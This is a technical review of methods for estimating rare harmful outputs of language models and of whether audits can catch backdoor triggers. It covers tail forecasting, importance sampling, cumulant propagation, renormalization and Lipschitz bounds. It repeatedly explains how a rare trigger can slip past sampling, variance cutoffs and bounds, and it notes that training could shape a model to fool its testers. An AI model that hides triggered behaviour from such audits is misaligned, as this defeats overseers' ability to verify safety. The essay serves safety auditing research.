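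Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and computed how likely several Claude models were to reply with a specific harmful instruction. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of that reply among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

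They also fitted a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and extended it into the tail. This forecast was too low 72% of the time. For the share of queries above a danger threshold, it was off by 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries and by 4.0 with 1,000, compared with about 0.8 for the line through the ten highest scores. The normal curve probably did worse in larger tests because the researchers forecast only shares smaller than one divided by the number of test queries, which lie further out in the tail when the test is larger.

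The forecasts depend on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two. The scores of dangerous queries must also follow the trend in the highest test scores. Suppose a backdoor phrase appears in one query in a million and always triggers the behavior, while queries without it have elicitation probabilities around 10⁻⁹. A test of 1,000 queries would then almost certainly contain none with the phrase, so the line through its ten highest scores would be the same as if the backdoor did not exist.

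### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the exaggeration. For a fixed query x, let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) the probability that a less safe copy gives it. With Φ equal to 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others,

q(x) = E[Φ(y) · P(y)/R(y)], with y drawn from the less safe copy

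Angell and colleagues make the copy by steering. They subtract a model's average activations on safe examples from its average activations on unsafe ones, then add the resulting vector to the model's activations as it generates text. Suppose harmful answers make up one in 10,000 of the original model's answers and half of the steered model's. Then 500 samples from the steered model contain about 250 harmful answers, with an average weight P/R of 1/5,000. The formula gives 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

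In practice the weights vary widely, which makes the estimate noisy. Angell and colleagues reduce the noise by blending the two models' next-token probabilities and switching to the original model after the first few tokens. On 313 harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. But this comparison can't confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 ordinary samples seldom contain a failure rarer than that.

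The formula is exact only if the less safe copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Blending guarantees this, but a small sample may still miss some of those answers. Suppose the original gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 10⁻⁴, and the copy gives the first kind half the time and the second once in a million. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will miss the second kind and put the total at half its true value. About one run in 1,000 will include it, with a weight of 100, and overestimate the total about 500-fold. The estimate is correct on average, but a single run will almost certainly give a figure that is too low.

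In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use the path between the two models. Their original is Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and the less safe version lacks the direction in its activations that produces refusals. At each token they mix the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities:

logits(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe

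At α = 1, the mixed model is the original model. Where the mixed model complied with a harmful request less than half the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well the method could separate those the model would grant at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never granted. The method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. This test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates each rate. They also caution that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model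 in which the behavior is more common.

Neither method gives information about a trigger phrase that is missing from the query. Steering a model or deleting its refusal direction makes refusals rarer but does not add the phrase. Both methods could correctly estimate that the model grants a request at a rate of 10⁻⁹, even if it would always grant that request when the user added three particular words.

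### Moving toward the tail in steps

Physicists often sample rare events without a second model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply their techniques to a small model that writes children's stories. For a completion y and an observable φ(y), they sample from

P_λ(y) ∝ e^(−λφ(y)) P(y)

which favors high or low values of φ depending on the sign of λ. The same kind of exponential factor appears in Cramér's formula for large deviations. One of their observables is a readability index, for which a rare event is a story about a rhinoceros that only a university student could easily read. The program repeatedly cuts the current story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that leads to the tilted distribution. Combining runs with different values of λ gives probabilities under the original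 model.

A readability index changes gradually, so the program can move toward the tail through a series of stories that are each slightly harder to read. A backdoor that either fires or does not may have no such intermediate steps.

Checking these methods takes a lot of computation. For a test involving toxic stories, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 ordinary samples to get a reference probability of 1.24×10⁻⁵. That corresponds to 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a standard error of about 28%. The methods under comparison, including that of Angell and colleagues, had 14,336 samples each. Ordinary sampling would most likely have found no toxic stories in that many samples.

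An auditor can avoid statistical error by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. If the beginning of an answer is harmful, all its continuations count as harmful, so one branch can cover many answers. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. Like the bound on stress in composites, this bound can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed the worst branches.

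When the prompts also vary, the estimate depends on how likely each prompt is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues constructed an explicit distribution with the help of a second language model in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), then concentrated their tests on increasingly severe behavior. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consume excessive resources, using as few as 200 evaluations. The resulting probability is valid only for the constructed distribution, which may assign almost no probability to a trigger phrase.

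### Searching inputs or extrapolating activations

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches to estimating how often a random input makes a given token a model's top choice. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of English words or of hexadecimal characters. They measured the true frequencies on 4.3 billion samples so they could check the estimates, and selected tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

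One approach is importance sampling over inputs. The simpler version uses gradients to find which tokens in each position tend to raise the target's logit, and samples those more often. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also account for combinations of tokens, such as when a target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. Both have to find inputs that produce the target, as a red team does.

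The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such an input. Wu and Hilton record the model's last internal activation on n random inputs and split each into two parts, aᵢ along a chosen direction and bᵢ for the rest. They choose the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, then treat them as fully independent. Every aᵢ can then go with every bⱼ, and the estimate is

the share of the n² combinations aᵢ + bⱼ that would produce the target

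With 65,536 recorded activations, this gives more than four billion combinations. A cruder version, also tried, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

Importance sampling performed best, followed by activation extrapolation. The Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. In an online comment, a researcher from the Alignment Research Center called this a negative result for the group's agenda, which had inspired activation extrapolation, but added that these were only the first experiments. The group's paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, notes that more advanced sampling methods, which were not tested, might have done even better.

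Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because search can fail to find any input that triggers the behavior. If Hilton's hypothetical hash trigger requires 40 leading zero bits, a searcher with 65,536 tries will almost certainly find nothing and estimate a probability of zero. Someone who treats the hash as a random number can immediately estimate 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², but only if they know that the network contains a hash check.

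The ranking also depends on the loss used to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper also adds multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. At each step, the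 program keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, and varies the copies slightly.

When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older extrapolation on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer a method with that tendency.

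Splitting also requires an assumption about how activations behave in the tail. In tuning experiments, assuming a Gaussian typically gave about five times the loss of assuming a heavier-tailed distribution. The heavier-tailed assumption still made some estimates far too low, mostly on hexadecimal inputs, because its tails did not match those of the actual activations.

### Calculating rare events from random weights

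For random networks, estimation is possible without any samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. (Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier paper with Hilton.) The weights are random and untrained, and the inputs are Gaussian. The task is to estimate one particular network's mean output over all inputs, given its weights.

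Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations forward one layer at a time:

1. The summary starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1, no correlations, and higher cumulants of zero.
2. A weight matrix W turns the list of means μ into Wμ and the table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants, which measure skewness and three-way dependence, transform in a similar way with three copies of W.
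3. The activation function then changes the shape of the distribution. For example, max(0, z) turns a standard Gaussian into a skewed distribution with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method approximates this step with a series and keeps the leading terms.
4. The same two operations repeat for each layer, and the mean at the output is the estimate.

The third step introduces the error. In a wide random network, two different neurons are almost uncorrelated, so the terms the method drops for such pairs are small. But each neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so dropping the terms that pair a neuron with itself would cause an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore compute those terms more carefully. Their mean squared error then falls as 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant in the summary.

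This description averages over inputs but keeps every neuron separate, whereas the mean-field density averages over both inputs and neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants, while the whole network in the main experiment has only about 330,000 weights. A more compact form of the third-order cumulants reduces the storage, but the description still needs far more numbers than a description of a gas by its pressure and temperature.

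To test rare events, Wu and colleagues made each neuron in the last hidden layer output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its mean output was a small probability. The network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the method used third-order cumulants. The same amount of computation would allow about 5,700 ordinary samples, which are useless for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1.8×10⁻⁶, the method's relative error was under 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about six million samples for the same accuracy. The method continued to beat all the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,700.

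The most detailed version was worse than sampling at estimating ordinary means when the networks had eight hidden layers instead of four. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling does.

Even so, this is the strongest counterexample to any claim that averaged descriptions cannot estimate tail probabilities. In the earlier example, the low cumulants barely revealed the extra point at 8 added to a Gaussian, but a random network has no such added point. The input to each of its neurons is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so that input's distribution is close to Gaussian and the low cumulants describe the small departures from it. A probability of 1.8×10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 4.6 standard deviations, and at that distance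 the tail still follows from the shape of the rest of the distribution.

Training can remove this advantage. According to the same Alignment Research Center post, particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The group's *Competing with sampling* describes a similar problem in networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. In the worst case, the largest cumulants are not the low-order ones, so the group does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for these networks.

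### Twenty features and one trigger

The Alignment Research Center has an example that shows both the power of such calculations and how they can fail. Suppose a detector calls an action catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once, and a separate feature of the network drives each direction. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

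(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Nobody could measure such a probability by sampling, but anyone who knows the 20 rates can multiply them.

Now suppose that one phrase, present in one input in a million, switches on all 20 features together. The features are otherwise independent, as before:

| Features active together | No shared trigger | With the shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One given feature | 0.01 | 0.010001 |
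| Two given features | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01×10⁻⁴ |
| Three given features | 10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Four given features | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01×10⁻⁶ |
| All 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

The true probability is 10³⁴ times the estimate, although each feature's rate has risen by only one part in 10,000 and the rate for a pair by 1%. Measuring one pair's rate that precisely takes about 100 million samples, and the phrase itself would appear in about 100 of them.

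Calculating exactly how often three of the features are active together would reveal the trigger. It would also put an upper limit of two in a million on the probability of a catastrophe, because all 20 features cannot be active together more often than any three of them are. If there were no trigger, the same reasoning would give a limit of one in a million, which is still vastly higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure comes entirely from assuming that the features are independent.

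A layer-by-layer description can also miss that two values have a shared cause. In another of the Alignment Research Center's examples, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the result. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But if h is too complicated for the description to capture, it treats the two results as independent coin flips, and the estimate is 0.5. The group concludes that an estimator would have to model all the layers together.

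The Alignment Research Center proposed a method for learning the important features from the network itself. It describes each layer's activations as a sum of independent features, and chooses the features that make the description fit best. The method computes the fit analytically, so rare inputs count, but the fit is an expectation, so they count only in proportion to their probability. Suppose a "lethality" feature improves the fit by 10 units on one input in a million. It contributes 0.00001 to the average. A feature that improves the fit by 0.001 on every input contributes 100 times as much, so a description with room for only one of them will leave out lethality. The group would like a loss that is more sensitive to the probability of catastrophe, and lists how to define it as a major open question.

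### Structure, randomness and the matching sampling principle

Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as partly structured and partly random, an idea they borrow from the mathematician Terence Tao's writing on the "dichotomy between structure and randomness" in the prime numbers. Training has selected the structured part because it lowers the loss, and the estimator would need an explicit account of it. Cumulant propagation or something similar could handle the random part. In the example with 20 features, the estimator would account for the shared trigger explicitly and treat only the remaining variation as independent.

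The Alignment Research Center stated this hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of its weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights. Given the explanation and enough time to run the network N times, the estimator's mean squared error is no larger than that of N random samples. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, the full version requires the estimator to do well on average over many related questions about the same network.

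The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the group has not formally defined. It mainly means that the estimator never assumes unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs and returns 1 on all 100 inputs that someone has tried, while a simple calculation from the weights suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as returning 1 and estimate 100/2¹⁰⁰, unless the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. By this standard, a long run of clean safety tests is almost no evidence about untested inputs, which is appropriate when a network may have a secret trigger.

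Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability 10⁻⁹, estimating that probability from a million samples gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always answered zero would have a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would beat sampling without detecting anything. The group also hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure to exploit. Its example is a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Someone who understands this structure can estimate the overall probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples.

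Developers also need a way to find the explanation. Under one version of the principle, every training algorithm has a matching algorithm that follows the training and produces an explanation using about as much computation. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, possibly without ever seeing a catastrophic input. Wu and colleagues tried such training on a small scale, teaching a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. It was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random networks.

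Computing exact estimates is infeasible in general. For example, a network might misbehave only on inputs that solve a certain logic puzzle, and determining whether such a puzzle has a solution can be extremely hard. If the puzzle consists of C randomly chosen conditions, each of which a random input satisfies with probability 7/8, then (7/8)^C is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a random input solves it. But that estimate could be badly wrong if the training process picked the puzzle because it has many solutions. The Alignment Research Center responds that the training process contained the information about how it chose the puzzle, so an explainer that follows the training could use that information too.

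*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the plan's aim as breaking a network into pieces that are simple and, unlike the 20 features with a common trigger, unable to "conspire". The group does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem in which an estimator must use structure of this kind, and the author says that continued failure to solve even toy examples would be a serious warning sign.

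The account also explains why watching the training may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than they could by running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. An auditor who receives only the finished weights, as many buyers do, could not watch the training.

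The distribution of real inputs is also a difficulty, because nobody can write a formula for what people type into a chatbot. The author is willing to learn this distribution from samples, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool its testers but the data has not been shaped that way. This seems reasonable for requests about homework or recipes, but it is less convincing for a backdoor, because the person who planted the trigger also decides when to send it.

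## Coarse-grained descriptions with a bound on what they leave out

Another reply to the argument about averages is to keep the coarse description and bound the effect of everything it leaves out. If an auditor could prove that the missing detail never changes a model's behavior by more than a small amount, the distribution of real inputs would matter much less. The proof would cover rare inputs as well as common ones, so nobody would need to know how often a trigger occurs. Physicists use a method called renormalization to work out what a coarse description can omit, and Greenspan and colleagues want to adapt it to neural networks.

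### How renormalization works

A renormalization step coarse-grains a system, merging fine details into fewer, coarser variables, and then rescales the result to the original scale. Physicists repeat the step many times and track which properties grow and which fade.

A long list of independent random numbers is enough to show the idea. Add the numbers in pairs, which halves the length of the list, then divide each sum by √2, which restores the original variance. Adding two independent copies doubles every cumulant, and dividing by √2 divides the k-th cumulant by 2^(k/2), so each step multiplies the k-th cumulant by

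2^(1 − k/2)

At each step, the mean grows by a factor of 1.41, the variance stays the same, the third cumulant shrinks to 71% of its value, and the fourth halves. After 20 steps, each number summarizes about a million of the original ones, and the fourth cumulant has fallen by the same factor. The numbers now follow a nearly Gaussian distribution, as the central limit theorem predicts. Physicists call the properties that grow relevant, those that shrink irrelevant, and those that stay the same marginal.

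What an auditor can ignore also depends on the observable. Take the earlier score that is Gaussian except for a one-in-a-million chance of equaling 8. Twenty steps combine about a million scores and divide each by 1,024, so an 8 shifts the final number by only 0.008, against a standard deviation of 1. An auditor who is predicting the total can ignore the extra chance of an 8. But the chance that at least one of the million scores reached 8 is about 65%, and without that extra chance it would be less than one in a billion. If a score of 8 sets off a harmful action, the 20 steps have removed the information the auditor needs.

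Very different materials can have the same coarse description after enough coarse-graining steps. Physicists call this universality, and it explains why certain magnets and fluids obey the same laws near their critical points. It is a drawback for an auditor, because two networks with the same coarse description may still differ in the details that the steps removed.

### The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want

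The proposed procedure would start from a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine, and an observable with an error budget ε. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a bound on how much the omitted features can change it. For example, a small sparse autoencoder may find a single "scientist" feature in a language model, where a larger one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. A coarse description could keep only "scientist" if the difference between Einstein and Turing never changed the observable by more than ε.

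Under the strict form of the guarantee, changes confined to the discarded directions, including improbable and potentially catastrophic ones, cannot move the observable by more than ε. Two networks with the same coarse description could then differ by at most 2ε in that observable. If ε were small enough, it would be impossible for only one of them to be dangerous, and the argument's fourth step would fail.

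Greenspan and colleagues call the underlying property separation of scales and stress that it is not guaranteed. For example, one exact way to coarse-grain a simple model of a flat magnet produces direct interactions between distant atoms. Physicists can delete these interactions to keep the description simple, but the simplified description no longer predicts the observables exactly.

In physics, such guarantees usually rely on locality, meaning that fine details mainly affect what is near them. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. A transformer can connect the first word of a long prompt directly to the last, so a trigger at the beginning can control an answer thousands of words later. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the right notion of scale will largely have to be found by experiment. They expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions,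 and warn that these guarantees may weaken in realistic settings.

They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behavior. In a standard textbook example from the theory of magnets, the magnetization m settles at the value that minimizes

−am² + um⁴

which is m = √(a/2u). With a = 1, m is 10 if u is 0.005 and 100 if u is 0.00005. In some versions of the theory, u shrinks with every step, which makes it look negligible, but setting it to zero would leave m without any finite value.

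In a footnote, Greenspan and colleagues say they think they can reasonably achieve a probabilistic bound, and describe a strict limit on every discarded component as the ideal. This is their most important concession for safety. Suppose a probabilistic bound guarantees that the discarded detail moves the observable by less than ε on all but one input in a million. A trigger that appears in one input in ten million could move the observable by more than ε without violating that guarantee, and an attacker who knew the trigger could send it as often as they liked.

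### A strong feature with little variance

One way to choose a cutoff is to rank directions in a network by their variance. Greenspan and colleagues describe a few directions that carry most of the variance and a tail of others that, for a given observable and error budget, "can be safely neglected". The choice of observable matters because a rare feature can contribute little variance and still have a large effect on some observables.

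Suppose a feature is zero on most inputs but has strength 100 on one input in a million. Its variance is

10⁻⁶ × 100² = 0.01

If the layer also has 1,000 ordinary directions, each with variance 1, the feature accounts for about 0.001% of the total variance, and a cutoff by variance would drop it first. Yet when the feature is active, its value is 100 times the standard deviation of an ordinary direction. If a harmful action occurs whenever the sum of the feature and one ordinary direction exceeds 50, the action will occur every time the feature is active and practically never otherwise.

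A feature with strength a and probability p has a variance of about pa². A cutoff at variance 1 therefore drops a one-in-a-million feature unless its strength exceeds 1,000, and a one-in-a-billion feature unless its strength exceeds about 32,000. Discarding the tail can also create a danger, as it did when compression activated Evans and Tanner's backdoors.

Another scheme ranks directions among the parameters by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in a parameter. It discards the directions that the data say least about, and researchers have used it to prune a toy autoencoder. For a yes-or-no output with probability q, the Fisher information of a parameter is the average over inputs of

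q(1 − q)d²

where d is how fast the parameter moves the score behind q. With q at 0.5, a parameter with d = 1 on every input has a Fisher information of 0.25. One with d = 100 on a millionth of inputs, and no effect elsewhere, has 0.0025. If the backdoor is reliable, so that q is 0.9999 when the trigger is present, the figure falls to about 0.000001. By this measure, a backdoor looks less important the more reliably it works.

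A reader of *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post from the same group, raised a related objection. The reader asked whether such methods could get beyond a tiger's overall thermodynamics to its cells and tissues, given only chemical measurements from randomly shuffled points inside the animal. The reply there was that physicists already handle non-uniform materials, such as semiconductors, by treating the nearest impurities one by one and averaging only over the distant ones. The hope is to explain a given behavior of a network by a few specific circuits plus an averaged background, much as Wu and colleagues would split the weights into structured and random parts.

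This approach needs a measurement that is sensitive to what the description leaves out, as silicon shows. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus hardly changes the crystal's density, but makes it conduct more than a million times better at room temperature. Measuring conductivity would therefore easily reveal the phosphorus in any sample, even though measuring density would not. A backdoor in a neural network has no effect as easy to measure unless someone supplies the trigger.

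### Ranking features by the harm they can do

To correct this, features can be ranked by their effect on a dangerous observable, such as a score for harmful output. The ranking has to use the largest effect, or the effect when the feature is active. The mean squared effect would not help, because in the example removing the feature changes the sum by 100 on one input in a million, which again gives a mean squared effect of 0.01.

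An auditor who has a list of features could switch each one on artificially and record the change in the harm score, without having to find an input that activates it. This would expose the feature of strength 100, but not the catastrophe in the Alignment Research Center's example, which happens only when 20 features are active at once. There are about 4×10⁸¹ groups of 20 among 100,000 features, too many to test one by one, so the auditor would need a mathematical bound that covers all the groups together.

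The auditor also has to name the observable in advance. If it is the rate of insecure code, the procedure can discard whatever makes Gaperon switch to French, since that doesn't affect the code. A list of known dangers is still useful, but the guarantee would not cover any danger missing from it.

The auditor could instead protect the whole output by requiring the coarse description to reproduce every answer to within ε. The description would then miss no harmful behavior, but it could discard almost nothing. For example, a language model may store the name of a village's mayor and use it on one input in a billion. The name is used as rarely as a backdoor and affects the output as much when it is used, so the description would have to keep both.

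Greenspan and colleagues list the choice of observables as one way their method could fail. They allow for probes of safety-relevant behavior, but expect many of the observables to be global quantities, guided by scaling laws. Global quantities suit the physics better than the safety problem, because a rare behavior barely changes quantities such as the loss.

### Lipschitz bounds

Mathematicians already have a way to limit what a discarded detail can do. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if

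‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs. If the later layers of a network have bound L, and the part of the activations that a description discards never has length greater than r, then discarding it changes the output by at most Lr. The limit depends on the largest size of the discarded part, so a small variance doesn't help. For the feature of strength 100 it gives 100L, which correctly tells the auditor not to drop it.

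Finding a small L that is certain to be valid is difficult. The simplest method calculates the largest factor by which each layer can stretch any vector, then multiplies these factors together. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal lengths and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the smallest valid L is 1, but the method gives 4. For 30 layers alternating in this way, the smallest valid L is still 1, but the method gives about a billion.

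Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. LipSDP, a well-known alternative to the simple product, solves one large optimization problem for the whole network. It often gives tight bounds, but its computing time rises steeply with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the problem into a small one for each layer, so computing time grows only in proportion to depth. Close to a given input, its bounds approach the exact rate of change. Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on randomly generated networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, or about a million weights at most. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the method gives bounds for the whole input space that are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

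Sampling-based estimates scale to larger networks and are often tight, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they have no formal certificate. One of them, CLEVER, measures slopes at sampled points and fits an extreme-value distribution to the steepest ones. Like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, it could miss a steep region that no sample comes near.

For transformers, the certain bounds are extremely loose. Standard attention has no finite bound at all, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. Their larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text:

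| Guaranteed bound | Tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, an auditor can be sure that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. That seems likely for ordinary text, but they measured those activations on a batch of 393,000 tokens, and a sample of that size provides little evidence about a trigger it doesn't contain.

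Even the model with a bound of 10 could have a backdoor. Its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, have a size of at most 1, so swapping one token for another changes the input by at most 2. Under the bound, the model's scores could then change by as much as 20, and a change of a few units can be enough to change the next word.

Small networks do better. A transformer with about two million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. On small photographs, a simple network with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,619, at about 45%, and was more robust to deliberate alterations of the images. Developers may therefore have more success training a network to have a small bound than trying to find a small bound for a network already trained, though so far this training has severely reduced accuracy at the larger size.

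### How small a weight change can matter

Replacing a network with a simpler one also changes its weights, so an auditor can ask how large that change must be to flip an answer. Evans and Tanner tested both of their results on this question: the exact formula for a change to one layer and the looser limit based on Lipschitz constants.

On a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes, the formula gave 0.104 for the fourth layer and 0.105 for the fifth as the smallest change that could flip the network's answer. Training the network to flip its answer with as small a change as possible produced changes of 0.110 and 0.112, about 6% larger. No change that flipped the answer, in any layer, was smaller than the formula's minimum.

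The looser limit can handle larger networks. For one image and a ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, it guarantees that the answer stays the same as long as the weights change by less than about 0.003. Evans and Tanner pruned the network, setting a growing share of its weights to zero. The guarantee covered pruning up to 10%, and the answer changed at 17%, when the change in the weights had reached 0.09. That is nearly 30 times the guaranteed change, though the limit looks fairly tight when measured by the share of weights removed. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the Lipschitz constant, which was estimated at the network's current weights.

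Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, does not meet the conditions of the exact formula. A local approximation suggested that a weight matrix could be compressed from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the model's answers, while under the Lipschitz limit the rank could be reduced only to about 2,100. Both figures apply only to the inputs tested. Evans and Tanner describe the approximation as a way to analyze sensitivity, not as a formal certificate.

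### Proofs about the parts left out

The existing result closest to the guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want is about circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers believe produce a behavior. Researchers usually test a circuit by running the network on an example with all the other components set to zero or to their average values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) set a much stricter test, in which the output must stay within a tolerance δ of the original when the other components take any values they could take on any input in a chosen region.

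They prove this with a verifier, a program that either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or fails to. It analyzes two linked copies of the network. One copy runs on the example, and the other runs on an arbitrary input from the region and supplies the values of the components outside the circuit. The search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove that the output stays within δ.

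Hadad and colleagues applied the method to small image networks for handwritten digits, everyday objects, road signs and views from a taxiing aircraft. Every circuit that it found met the standard, by construction. Of the circuits found with the usual zero or average values, only 33% to 63% did, depending on the task, although they were about the same size. The usual search took less than a second per circuit, and the verified one took from three minutes to an hour and a half. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. (The guarantee in *Certified Circuits* (2026) is of a different kind. It limits how far small edits to a dataset can change which components belong to a circuit, but not how far the rest of the network can move the output.)

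The proof covers only the region given to the verifier. Gu and colleagues' backdoored digit reader, for example, misreads digits when a bright mark appears in a corner. A region that allows only slight changes to each pixel excludes the mark, so the search may discard the components that detect it. If the region lets the corner pixels take any value, those components can push the output beyond δ, and the search has to keep them. The auditor would have to include the corner in the region but would not need to know the mark's shape. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a region that included every ten-token trigger would contain about 10⁴⁷ phrases, and the verifier would have to prove the bound for all of them together.
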